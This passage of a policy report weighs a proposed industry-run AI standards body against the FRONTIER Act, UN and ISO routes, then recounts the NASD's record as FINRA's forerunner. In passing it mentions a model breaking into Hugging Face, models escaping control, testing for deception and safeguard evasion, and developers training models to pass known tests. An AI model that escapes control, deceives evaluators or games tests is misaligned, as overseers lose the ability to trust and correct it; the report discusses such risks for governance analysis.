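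A threshold of this kind can rise as the best models improve, or it can stay fixed. Suppose Pellam, the hypothetical company a little behind the leaders, builds a model that can do whatever the best model could do a year ago, including break into computer networks. If the body has raised its threshold in step with the best models, Pellam is exempt, though its model is as dangerous as one that had to be tested last year. If the threshold is fixed, Pellam must submit its model for testing, and before long so must almost every other developer. Hassabis wants thresholds that keep pace with AI's capabilities, which suggests a rising threshold. That would spare small companies much of the work of testing, but it would also leave dangerous models untested.

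A company with a frontier model would share it with the standards body for review up to 30 days before release. The plan sets no minimum, so a company that shared its model two days before release would technically comply. Testers would measure how much the model could contribute to cyberattacks or biological weapons, and look for signs that it deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Federal agencies and the US national laboratories would help with tests related to national security.

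The companies would help develop the tests at first. Hassabis wants the body to eventually write its own tests and keep them secret from the companies, because a developer that knows the questions can train its model to pass without making it safer. The body would also replace tests that had become too easy, perhaps every three months.

Review before release would miss some of the danger. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face this summer was still unreleased, so a rule that applies in the last month before release might have come too late. The Standards Authority's planned rules on reporting safety and security incidents could help, since an incident can happen at any stage. But California already requires large developers to report serious incidents, and New York will from January 2027. A private rule would add something only if it covered more kinds of incident or more companies,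 or made the reports more useful.

The authority would also accredit outside auditors and clarify how companies should carry out the safety promises they have already made. An accredited auditor might have settled February's dispute over whether OpenAI broke its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, if OpenAI had agreed to accept the auditor's interpretation. It is unclear who would assign auditors to companies, or what would happen to a company that failed an audit.

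Under Hassabis's plan, participation would be voluntary until the tests proved effective and robust. After that, developers could sell a frontier model in the United States only if it passed them. Hassabis does not say who would decide that the tests were good enough. He also suggests the body could coordinate a slowdown in development if the risks became serious enough.

Without government backing, the Standards Authority could not make its tests mandatory. It would have to rely on customers, insurers, cloud providers or legislators to require them.

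Membership is also unsettled. 李 reports that the first round of assessments would probably leave out Meta and many developers of *open-weight models*, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The standards could still apply to them later if their models crossed the threshold, so a company might have no part in writing the first standards but have to follow them a year later.

The working group has not decided whether the authority should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this testing. Some members doubt that CAISI has the resources to test increasingly complex models and want to add further tests to its work. If the authority tested models separately, a company might pass one set of tests and fail the other, and nobody has said which result would count.

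### Who objects, and to what

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has made the clearest objection to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic writing the planned standards. On 13 September he accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He accepted that AI needs guardrails but wrote that the dispute is over "who writes them, who gets to participate" and whose interests they protect.

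Cohere's record makes it harder to tell how much the company cares who writes the rules. It signed the White House commitments and the Seoul pledge even though its larger rivals had influenced both. But those agreements let Cohere decide how much to do, and it published the lowest-scoring of the frameworks Stelling and colleagues graded. Outside auditors would give it less room to repeat that. Gomez may well object to larger rivals writing the rules, but his company would also have reason to dislike closer checks under rules written by anyone else.

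Meta's opposition also seems to go beyond who writes the rules. Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against an industry standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). But Meta also declined to sign the European code of practice, which independent experts drafted, so it cannot have refused that code because its competitors wrote it.

Huang disputes the danger itself. On 14 September he called recent warnings about AI "irresponsible" and said the prospect of AI destroying humanity "is not grounded on science". If he is right, there is little reason for a common rule against that danger, whoever writes it. His remarks were about the warnings, not the Standards Authority, although he had also opposed the earlier government plan. Nvidia also has a commercial interest, since its sales would probably fall if AI companies slowed down.

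For developers of open-weight models, the two kinds of objection are hard to separate. Some people in the industry worry that the authority will become a barrier to entry and that these developers will struggle to take part in drafting the standards. Hassabis's plan would give open-weight developers seats on the board, but it would also require developers to deal with critical vulnerabilities found after release. A company that has published its model's parameters cannot recall the copies people have downloaded, whereas OpenAI can change or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers.

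That requirement would be harder for open-weight developers to meet even if a neutral author had written it. There may be a good safety reason to treat their models more strictly before release, because nobody can recall them afterwards. A seat on the board would let these developers argue against the requirement, but they might still lose.

Musk and Sacks were more favourable. In July Musk called Hassabis's plan a good starting point for discussions. In September he went further and backed Amodei's call for a slowdown, which would burden developers far more than a month of testing. His support is weak evidence of how xAI would behave, since the company released a coding model that had failed the threshold in its own framework.

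Other critics want stricter rules and do not trust the companies to write them. On 16 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined Consumer Reports, Common Cause, the Future of Life Institute and others in a letter to the Senate asking for binding standards set by "the government, not AI companies" (ARI, 2026). Part of their complaint was that the companies had not been fully open about models escaping control, and that outsiders could not tell whether companies were keeping even their own promises.

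Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now leads the safety research organisation LawZero, saw the practical case for starting with voluntary standards, but he wanted independent audits and a precise plan for making the standards mandatory.

### The charge of regulatory capture

*Regulatory capture* happens when regulated companies shape the rules to serve themselves instead of the public. Critics accuse the three companies of two forms of it. Gomez says the rules will be too hard on outsiders. The technology analyst Carmi Levy worries that they will be too soft on the companies that write them, and called Hassabis's proposal a "self-serving roadmap" for an industry that is racing ahead regardless of the harm. Critics have accused FINRA of the same leniency for years.

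The same standard could both burden smaller developers and fail to improve safety. A hypothetical standard might require every frontier developer to spend $20 million on testing and documentation, but set no level of danger at which a company must hold back a model. Compliance would cost 0.1% of annual revenue for a company with $20 billion and 10% for a rival with $200 million. Both could release certified models however dangerous they were, so certification would not necessarily make the models any safer.

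The worry about costs has some basis. 财联社 cites earlier OECD warnings that high fixed costs, scarce computing power and concentrated infrastructure already make the AI market hard to enter. Analysts think compliance costs could become another barrier for small developers.

Hassabis's plan would partly protect startups by exempting models below the frontier, so a startup would pay nothing until its model could compete with the best. But the exemption would end just when the startup began to threaten the companies that wrote the standard. It might not help much before then either, because a hospital choosing between a certified model and an uncertified one might not care that the second was exempt.

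Hassabis also points out that testing powerful models takes skilled people and a lot of computing power, and he expects most of the money to come from industry. To offset the companies' influence, he would put independent technical experts on the board and let any organisation qualify as a frontier developer by building a good enough model. He does not say in his essay who would appoint the experts, how many votes they would have, or whether the companies could cut the budget after a decision they disliked, though the body's independence would largely depend on these details.

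In September, OpenAI endorsed a plan that would require AI companies to submit to third-party safety reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. This counts against the suspicion that OpenAI wants private standards only to avoid a law. It is weaker evidence against Gomez's charge, because a large company can gain from a mandatory audit that it can afford more easily than its rivals can.

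A better defence of the three companies may be that the present situation is worse. ARI (2026), in an August blueprint for federal AI rules, says that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on criteria it has not specified. If so, Pellam already faces a powerful rule-writer whose rules it cannot read. With a published standard, Pellam would at least know what to do, even if a competitor had written it. This is a reason to publish rules, but someone other than the three companies could do so.

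Under Buchanan and Keohane's test, the companies' claim to a right to rule depends partly on whether a feasible alternative would bring much greater benefits.

### Other ways to choose the authors

The most developed alternative in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026 with four colleagues. It would let developers write their own safety frameworks, as the Californian law does, but would also have outsiders judge whether the frameworks are good enough, which that law does not.

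The bill would require a large frontier developer to publish a framework and hire an auditor each year to check its compliance. A very large developer would also face continuing assessment by an *independent verification organisation*, a private body licensed by the government. FAI, a think tank that supports the bill, says these verifiers would judge whether the framework, if followed properly, would adequately reduce catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department would set the licensing criteria and step in only when a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

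The verifiers' job is more important than the auditors' because a verifier could tell a company to promise more, while an auditor can only hold it to the promises it wrote for itself.

| | Hassabis's proposal | Standards Authority, as reported | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the requirements | An industry-funded body with outside experts on its board | A body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic set up | Each developer, subject to a verifier's judgement |
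| Who checks | The body, with federal agencies | Accredited auditors, and perhaps the authority itself | Hired auditors and licensed verifiers |
| Who could stop a release | The body, once its tests became mandatory | Nobody, so far as anyone has announced | The Commerce Department, in an emergency |
| Government's role | Oversight | None planned | Licensing and emergency powers |

Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, argues that any detailed technical rule written into law would soon be out of date. It wants verifiers to compete and improve their methods, while the law holds all of them to one standard, adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk. On this view, no single company or agency needs to know the best test in advance.

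Competition could also make the verifiers lenient. According to a summary of an earlier version of the bill, quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, developers "must retain" a licensed verifier, which suggests that each developer would choose its own. Pellam might choose between two licensed verifiers, one that spends two months on its framework and usually demands changes, and another that takes two weeks and rarely does. The second would probably get the contract, which would give the first a reason to become more lenient. Developers would no longer write the standard alone, but their choice of verifier could affect how strictly it was applied.

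Strict licensing would reduce the problem if the Commerce Department identified verifiers that were too lenient and revoked their licences. It would be simpler for the department to assign verifiers to developers, perhaps at random, and bill the developers. Verifiers could then compete on the quality of their work without having to please the companies they judge.

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which received it on 23 July. If this Congress does not pass it before the next one meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

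Another option is Hassabis's original idea of putting the self-regulator under a federal agency. The agency could reject standards that served only the companies that wrote them, and hear complaints from other companies. The SEC already has explicit statutory authority to supervise self-regulatory organisations, as Kahn notes, but it got that authority for securities markets and has no special knowledge of AI. Legal scholar Kevin Frazier asks whether such a delegation would be constitutional (*Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny*, Legal Theory Blog, 2026). The question would matter most once the tests became mandatory, because a private body would then be deciding who may sell a product.

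In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, Steele (2026) accepts a narrow role for a self-regulator but insists that it cannot replace public oversight. ARI's blueprint goes further by having the federal government set minimum standards for every covered developer's framework. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell proposed mandatory safety standards and continuous independent testing (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*). A company that objected to a federal standard could at least complain to elected officials, who do not sell a competing model.

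People in government who can write such standards are hard to find. Frazier argues that existing government systems are poorly suited to detecting the risks of advanced models or judging the companies' safeguards. CAISI, the obvious candidate for the job, has had trouble keeping a director. The administration replaced its original choice, Colin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic, and Chris Fall left the post in July (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Many of the people who understand frontier models best have worked for the companies that build them. A government that refuses to hire them will struggle to write good rules, but hiring them will bring some of the same suspicion that the Standards Authority faces.

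## American, Chinese and United Nations claims to set AI rules

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic sell their models worldwide, so the standards body they are planning would matter well beyond the United States. But neither the companies nor the American government can legislate for other countries. An American rule reaches a foreign developer only if it wants something Americans control, and Chinese and European rules have the same limit.

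A developer usually follows another country's rules because it wants to sell there. Suppose Pellam is a Canadian company and the United States makes Hassabis's tests compulsory. Pellam must pass them to sell to American hospitals. It could still sell an untested model in Canada, but maintaining two versions is expensive, so it will probably test everything it releases. When companies follow European Union rules even in countries where those rules do not apply, scholars call it the "Brussels effect".

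Control over market access gives a state less power over a developer that gives its model away. If a Chinese company publishes a model's parameters, an American ban on selling the model loses the company little revenue, and people elsewhere can keep using their copies. A developer with a large enough home market can also do without foreign ones.

### The American companies and the American president

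The heads of the three companies turned first to the US government, and the body Hassabis proposed would have tested foreign models as well as American ones. Fortune (2026) reported that staff at several rival AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to support an international effort to develop ways to "pace" AI development.

Altman and Amodei then took their case to a high-level UN Security Council meeting on 23 September, as Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports. Altman asked for common ways to measure models' capabilities and risks. Amodei wanted common tests for misuse and loss of control, and a system for states to verify each other's commitments. He also suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

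That ban would be shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense, because the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids the weapons themselves. Verification would be much deeper, since a state would have to let outsiders examine its most capable models, including some that its armed forces might use.

President Trump had rejected the whole approach a day earlier. He told the General Assembly that his country would have no part in a "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He said his government would encourage the technology, "not rein it in".

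Later that week, however, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel between their governments for AI incidents, according to the White House and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two countries would also hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House expected to meet by November. Trump seems to object mainly to a body that would give many states a say over American companies, since he was willing to talk directly to the one state whose developers compete closely with them. The incident channel sets no standards, so each government can warn the other about an escaped model and still test its own models however it likes.

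The American claim to set AI rules is awkward because other countries may have to accept standards that private American companies write and no American regulator supervises, while the American president refuses to let an international body supervise them.

### China and the United Nations

In its official texts, China gives the United Nations the central role. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for equal rights and rules for all countries and a stronger voice for developing ones. It also supported talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a separate World AI Cooperation Organization, with its headquarters provisionally in Shanghai.

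This argument from participation appeals to governments that have had no part in writing the American frameworks. It also suits China, because a forum that gives developing countries more votes would reduce American influence, and a headquarters in Shanghai would give China the advantages of hosting.

China's binding domestic rules concentrate on what AI services tell the public. Measures that took effect in August 2023 cover generative AI offered to people in mainland China. A provider whose service could sway public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm, and what the service generates must uphold "core socialist values". A foreign company must accept these rules to serve the Chinese public, just as Pellam must accept American tests to sell to American hospitals. Few other governments would want to copy them. China's non-binding national AI Safety Governance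 Framework, issued in 2024 and revised in 2025, is closer to the concerns of the American companies because it covers weapons and the loss of human control.

The UN has a better claim than any single state to speak for everyone, but less power to enforce rules. General Assembly resolutions on AI are recommendations. The Security Council can bind every UN member, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. Secretary-General António Guterres wants a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, with independent oversight, but neither the United States nor China would have to follow it without its own consent.

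President Lula of Brazil complained that a few technology companies were bypassing the UN and its scientific panel on AI. Altman and Amodei came to the Security Council the next day, but they had already spent two months working on standards with Google.

### The September call and the states that stayed out

A group of small and middle-sized countries tried to write some AI rules of their own. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, recruited other leaders partly by text message, and Canada's Mark Carney agreed within ten minutes. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reports that these leaders saw the United States as reluctant to deal with the risks.

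The result, President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), appeared on 21 September, and the Dutch government published it a day later. The official text makes three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can get expertise and trusted evaluations.
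3. UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain thresholds of capability.

In the first request, the leaders asked companies to make testing mandatory, but a company cannot bind its competitors, and the leaders did not name an authority that could. The third request commits states only to explore.

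Outlets have reported different numbers of signatories, partly because the call stayed open. The Finnish text lists 22 names, from 20 countries and the European Commission (Finland's president and prime minister both signed). Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries on 22 September. By 2 November there were about 30, according to Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026). The first signatories extended beyond the West to include Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but no Latin American country was among them.

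The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed when Stanciuc made her count. The American absence is easy to explain after Trump's speech. China's is harder to explain because it has supported talks on a UN institution for years. It may have disliked the demand for outside evaluators, the fact that its rivals' allies had drafted the text, or both.

The signatories do have some power over developers in the absent countries. The European Commission can already enforce the AI Act against any company that offers a general-purpose model in the Union. Kenya and Moldova have no market of that size, which may be why the second request matters more to them. A country that cannot test a model itself has to rely on the developer or another government to say whether it is safe.

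International agreement on AI has become narrower since 2023, at least by the measure of whether the two leading states take part.

| Text | United States | China | What signatories accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | A shared list of opportunities, risks and needs for action |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Signed | Absent | That certain capabilities could pose severe risks |
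| Call for Control, September 2026 | Absent at launch | Absent at launch | Calls for mandatory testing and for exploring a new institution |
| Paris declaration, November 2026 | Absent at launch | Absent at launch | Compliance with standards that national authorities set or recognise |

The first two rows come from Infosecurity Magazine's *28 Countries Sign Bletchley Declaration on Responsible Development of AI* and the UK government's list for Seoul. The pattern fits Downs and colleagues' argument that states sign shallow agreements more readily than deep ones. But the United States also changed presidents between the second and third texts, and four texts are too few to separate the two explanations.

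### Macron's objection and the Paris declaration

The French president, Emmanuel Macron, had a different complaint from Lula's. He told the General Assembly that countries should be able to audit AI models themselves instead of relying on "a handful of private actors", Global Times reports. A well-written foreign standard would not remove this dependence, because if France cannot examine a model itself, it cannot tell whether the standard works or whether the developer has met it.

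Macron wanted independent states to pool their computing power and money to build an open frontier model. Duma's *Макрон призова за алтернативен изкуствен интелект* (2026) reports his warning that they otherwise risked becoming vassals of one of the two great powers. The plan would give them more independence, but it is less clear that it would make anyone safer, because it would add another competitor to a race that Macron said France intends to take part in.

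France did sign the next text, on 9 November, alongside Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere. In the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories promise "strict compliance" with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. They also agree to publish their less sensitive test results in a common format.

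The Paris promise appears to contradict the plan for a private standards body, the Standards Authority, which two of the signatories, Anthropic and OpenAI, are helping to create. The two may be compatible because the promise covers only "recognized" standards. If the American government recognised the Standards Authority's rules, Anthropic and OpenAI could keep their promise by following standards they had written themselves. If it recognised none, they would have no American standards to comply with, though they would still have to meet European ones in Europe.

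Cohere's signature is consistent with Gomez's complaint about who writes the rules, since the declaration puts national authorities in charge. Signing has had no downside for Cohere so far. Neither Google, the third company behind the Standards Authority, nor any Chinese company was among the first signatories.

### What Chinese developers borrow

Some Chinese companies have joined initiatives that began in the West. Zhipu AI was among the original sixteen companies that signed the Seoul pledge in May 2024, and 01.AI and MiniMax joined later. By the end of 2025, none of the three had published the safety framework it had promised.

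In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments from China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. They promised to set up safety teams and to attack their own models in search of weaknesses, much as the signatories of the White House and Seoul texts had done. DeepSeek had not joined the foreign pledge, but it was evidently willing to make promises of this kind to a Chinese body.

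The closest Chinese counterpart to an American framework comes from outside the large companies. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework that resembles Anthropic's policy in design. It sets "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" that give early warning, for risks including biological weapons, cyberattacks and deception.

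Some of the resemblance may have arisen independently, because anyone worried that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon will sooner or later test whether it can. In other cases the borrowing is clear. When DeepSeek described its R1 model in *Nature* in 2025, it reported results on several public safety tests, one of which used hostile prompts that Anthropic had compiled.

A developer can use Anthropic's test without accepting Anthropic's authority to set rules. Suppose Pellam copies a rival's biological-weapons test because the test is good, and the rival then doubles the test's length. If Pellam has borrowed only the method, it will check whether the longer version finds more dangers, and may decide that it does not. If Pellam accepts the rival as a rule-writer, it has a reason to lengthen its own test even before anyone has shown that the longer version is better.

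By this standard, Chinese developers have borrowed American methods but show little sign of accepting American authority. Borrowing is enough for some purposes, since a good test detects the same danger whoever invented it. It is less useful to a government comparing two models, because each developer can alter the test or leave out results it dislikes. The Paris signatories hope that an existing network of government bodies, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, can make methods and results more comparable across regions. States could cooperate on this without agreeing on who may stop a model's release.

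### Whether international standards bodies could write the rules

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are obvious neutral candidates to write AI rules. They already write technical standards by consensus and give each member country one vote. Their joint committee on AI has 45 participating countries, including the United States and China, and 25 observers.

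For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts who write AI standards, use them or work for competing bodies. They asked about fairness standards for language models, which they do not present as representative of all AI governance. Fairness is harder to standardise than some safety questions because countries disagree about what it means. One interviewee noted that a standard built on an American rule of thumb for detecting hiring discrimination would be illegal to use in Britain. The problems of time and participation apply beyond fairness standards.

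ISO takes 18, 24 or 36 months to develop a standard. If a committee had started work at the time of the Seoul pledge in May 2024, it would have finished between November 2025 and May 2027. In the meantime, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and OpenAI rewrote its framework more than once. Faster procedures exist, but Roberts and Ziosi think they are still too slow for AI and that their lighter scrutiny makes it easier for companies to capture the result.

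Equal votes do not produce equal influence. Several interviewees said that large technology companies place experts on the national committees of different countries, which lets one company influence several votes. One contrasted well-paid experts who spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society representatives who struggle to find five. Another estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to feel comfortable in the process. Small companies take little part, as do delegates from poorer countries, who often abstain. Attempts to bring in more people have slowed the work further, because newcomers reopen questions that others had nearly settled.

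OpenAI, by contrast, was largely absent from this work, according to the interviewees. It had no tradition of taking part and little reason to start. Railways have to agree on a gauge for their trains to run on each other's tracks, but an AI model works without meeting a safety standard, so someone else has to give developers a reason to comply. Interviewees said that few organisations had adopted the existing international AI standards.

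Customers may not be able to make AI developers get certified. In some industries a few dominant buyers can force their suppliers to do so, but the buyers of AI models are spread across the whole economy. The Standards Authority has the same problem if it hopes that customers will enforce its rules.

Pressure to follow international standards is more likely to come from governments. In the European Union, companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by following standards from the European standards organisations, and many of those standards derive from ISO and IEC work. World Trade Organization rules also encourage countries to base technical regulations on international standards, though with broad exceptions. An ISO standard could therefore become nearly compulsory in many countries even though no single country wrote it.

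Roberts and Ziosi conclude that ISO and its counterparts should write general standards on well-understood matters, such as how a company should manage risk, and leave the newest technical problems to others. Government AI safety institutes and industry consortia, which work faster, would supply the detailed tests. This division makes good use of each body's strengths, but how demanding a rule is often depends on the details. ISO might require Pellam to test whether its models would help with biological weapons and to record the results, while a consortium of Pellam's larger rivals decided how hard the test should be and what counted as passing.

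## The securities industry's self-regulator, the model for the AI plan

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), Hassabis's model for an AI standards body, is a private non-profit corporation with more than 3,000 member *broker-dealers*, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. Most of these firms have no part in drafting any particular rule, but they have to follow it because a firm that loses its FINRA membership cannot stay in the business.

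### Why brokers cannot stay outside

In 1792, twenty-four stockbrokers signed the agreement from which the New York Stock Exchange grew. For most of American history, the exchanges disciplined their own members with little government oversight. Courts upheld expulsions on the grounds that brokers had agreed to the rules when they chose to join.

Many dealers traded outside the exchanges, in the over-the-counter market. In 1938 Congress passed the Maloney Act to regulate them through an association of their own, under SEC supervision. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) became that association in 1939. In 2007 it absorbed the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange and became FINRA.

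For a time, a dealer could stay out of the NASD and have the SEC regulate it directly. Congress abolished that option in 1983, partly because the SEC would have needed many more staff to supervise such firms as closely as the NASD did. FINRA is now the only association of its kind, so a dealer cannot join a different one.

Members' fees and fines fund FINRA. Its $1.3 billion budget is almost as large as the SEC's (Thomas, 2026, *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*). The SEC must approve FINRA's rules and can add to them or remove them. By law, the rules must protect investors and may not unfairly favour some dealers over others or fix minimum profits.

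FINRA has few powers beyond its control of membership. It cannot subpoena witnesses or sue a firm to collect a fine. Firms pay their fines because FINRA can suspend or expel them.

### The ninety-second rule

In 1982, under SEC rules, the NASD adopted a plan that required dealers to report trades promptly so that investors could see current prices. By the 1990s, dealers had to report trades in leading over-the-counter stocks within 90 seconds and mark any report that missed the deadline as late.

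A rule of this kind starts as a proposal to the SEC. As Thomas describes the current procedure, a minor change takes effect immediately, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. A major revision must first go through public comment and get SEC approval, a process that often takes a few months.

Suppose a dealer sells 20,000 shares at 10:00 and does not report the sale until 10:04. The delay may be deliberate, since it gives the dealer time to buy replacement shares before the market learns of the large trade. In the early 1990s, an NASD examiner might have caught this by comparing a sample of time-stamped order tickets with the reported times. The staff would then have asked a committee made up mostly of people from member firms for permission to bring a case. The same committee could judge the case, and the dealer could appeal to the NASD's board, then to the SEC and finally to a federal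 court.

Dealers often ignored the rule. The SEC found in a 1996 report on the NASD that dealers reported at least 3.6 percent of trades late between February and December 1994, compared with 0.09 percent on the New York Stock Exchange. In a sample of trades between dealers, about another 6.7 percent were late but not marked as late. The NASD had brought very few cases, and the penalties were often lighter than its own guidelines recommended. It began to enforce the rule more seriously in late 1994, and late reporting fell the next year.

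### The missing eighths

The NASD also owned the Nasdaq stock market, where dealers called *market makers* posted their prices on a shared electronic system. Each market maker posted a price at which it would buy a stock and a slightly higher one at which it would sell. The gap between the highest buying price and the lowest selling price on the market is the *spread*, which is a cost to investors and income for dealers.

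Most Nasdaq prices then moved in eighths of a dollar. Christie and Schultz's *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (1994) examined 100 actively traded Nasdaq stocks and 100 on the New York Stock Exchange. In 70 of the Nasdaq stocks, including Apple, dealers almost never posted a price ending in an odd eighth, such as $20 1/8 or $20 3/8.

Without odd eighths, the spread cannot be narrower than a quarter of a dollar. An investor who bought 1,000 shares at $20 1/2 and immediately sold them at $20 1/4 would lose $250. If one dealer raised its buying price to $20 3/8, the loss would be $125. The average Nasdaq stock had eleven market makers and some had more than fifty, so it was surprising that none tried to win business this way. Christie and Schultz could not explain the pattern with trading activity or the other usual influences on spreads, so they asked whether the dealers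 were tacitly colluding.

Dealers had little to gain from offering better prices, because a market maker usually filled its own customers' orders at the best price anyone had posted, even a competitor's. A better price therefore won few extra orders and reduced what every dealer earned, including the one who offered it. *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes* argues that this price matching can explain the missing eighths without collusion.

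Barclay (1997), in *Bid-ask spreads and the avoidance of odd-eighth quotes on Nasdaq*, tested the collusion theory on 472 stocks that moved from Nasdaq to other exchanges. Spreads fell much further for the stocks whose dealers had avoided odd eighths. This supports Christie and Schultz, although Barclay was a paid consultant to investors suing the dealers.

Newspapers reported the original study on 26 and 27 May 1994. *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie, Harris and Schultz, 1994) found that dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft suddenly began to use odd eighths on the 27th, and that average spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half. Nothing about the companies had changed overnight. Publicity may not have been the only cause, since an NASD executive had urged market makers at a meeting three days earlier to narrow their spreads.

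The most convincing evidence came from Instinet, an anonymous trading system that ordinary investors could not use. The SEC found that the same market makers quoted the same stocks there in odd and even eighths almost equally often. Posting a better price on Instinet did not lower what dealers could charge the public.

### A rule that dealers did obey

The SEC subpoenaed recordings of traders' telephone lines and listened to thousands of hours of them. It found that dealers followed an unwritten convention about when they could quote prices in odd eighths of a dollar. Senior traders taught it to junior ones as a professional "ethic". Anyone who broke it might get angry telephone calls, and some competitors would refuse to trade with them. One trader said he gave in to such calls early in his career because "I wanted to be accepted". The Justice Department, which ran its own investigation,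 found no evidence that all the dealers had ever expressly agreed to the convention.

Before May 1994, trading in more than 90 percent of American Nasdaq stocks priced above $10 followed the convention. Dealers kept this private rule much more faithfully than the official rule on reporting trades, even though no statute backed it. The convention made them money, and every competitor could see a breach on screen within seconds. Late trade reports were harder to spot, and few other dealers had a reason to complain about them.

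The NASD had known about the "ethic" and the telephone calls for years. Members of its trading committee described both at a meeting in June 1990, and the committee decided to leave the matter to a trade association. Two years later, a senior executive recommended in a memorandum that the NASD protect dealers who offered better prices from harassment. Top management received the memorandum but did not investigate.

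After Christie and Schultz published their findings, the NASD denied the problem and paid for research to discredit them. One research contract had given it the right to suppress an economist's results by paying $1,000.

### Why small firms complained

Market makers held most of the seats on Nasdaq's board and on the committees that ran the NASD's disciplinary system. Some smaller firms complained that the NASD targeted them because market makers disliked how they traded. These firms made heavy use of the Small Order Execution System, which automatically filled small customer orders at the market makers' posted prices.

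The SEC did not decide whether the small firms had broken any rules, but its findings largely support their complaint. The NASD set up a telephone line for reporting violations of the small-order rules and carried out special inspections of the firms. A New York committee made up largely of people from market-making firms delayed membership applications from firms that seemed likely to use the system actively, and pressed for restrictions on them. After the NASD brought one disciplinary case in 1992, a senior executive congratulated the staff on the service they had given "our market maker customers".

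The NASD was much less energetic when small firms complained. In 1994 they filed several thousand complaints that market makers had refused to trade at their posted prices. An NASD committee excluded most of the complaints from possible discipline, using criteria that conflicted with the NASD's own rule. From 1991 to 1994, the NASD brought only six formal cases of this kind against firms that also belonged to the New York Stock Exchange, which included the larger firms. It brought thirteen in 1995, once it knew that the SEC was concerned.

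### What changed after 1996

In July 1996 the Justice Department brought and settled an antitrust case against leading dealers. The following month the SEC censured the NASD, which settled without admitting or denying the findings. The NASD committed $100 million over five years to better surveillance and more enforcement staff. It also hired professional hearing officers and ended the industry committees' power to veto cases.

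The NASD had already begun to separate regulation from running a market. In April 1996 it delegated the two jobs to separate subsidiaries, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Notice of Filing and Order Granting Temporary Accelerated Approval* (1996). People from outside the industry received a majority of the seats on the parent board and half the seats on each subsidiary's board.

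Another reform required Nasdaq's public display, from January 1997, to include the prices that market makers offered on private systems such as Instinet, according to Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003). Dealers could no longer offer better prices on those systems without showing them to the public.

FINRA's board still gives outsiders more seats than the industry. Of its 22 to 25 members, ten come from the industry and one is the chief executive, according to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026). The other 11 to 14 are public members, who make up half of the board at its smallest size and a majority at any other. The board appoints them from a nominating committee's list, rather than having member firms elect them, as AltsWire's *FINRA Appoints Four Industry Leaders to Its Board of Governors* explains. Industry members therefore help choose the public members who are supposed to balance them.

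Large firms elect three governors, small firms three and mid-size firms one, and each firm votes only within its own size group. This guarantees small firms a voice they lacked in the NASD of the early 1990s, though their three governors cannot block a decision alone. Scott Curtis, the board's chair since 2025, is an executive of Raymond James Financial and holds one of the large-firm seats (FINRA, 2026).

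### Alpine and the power to expel

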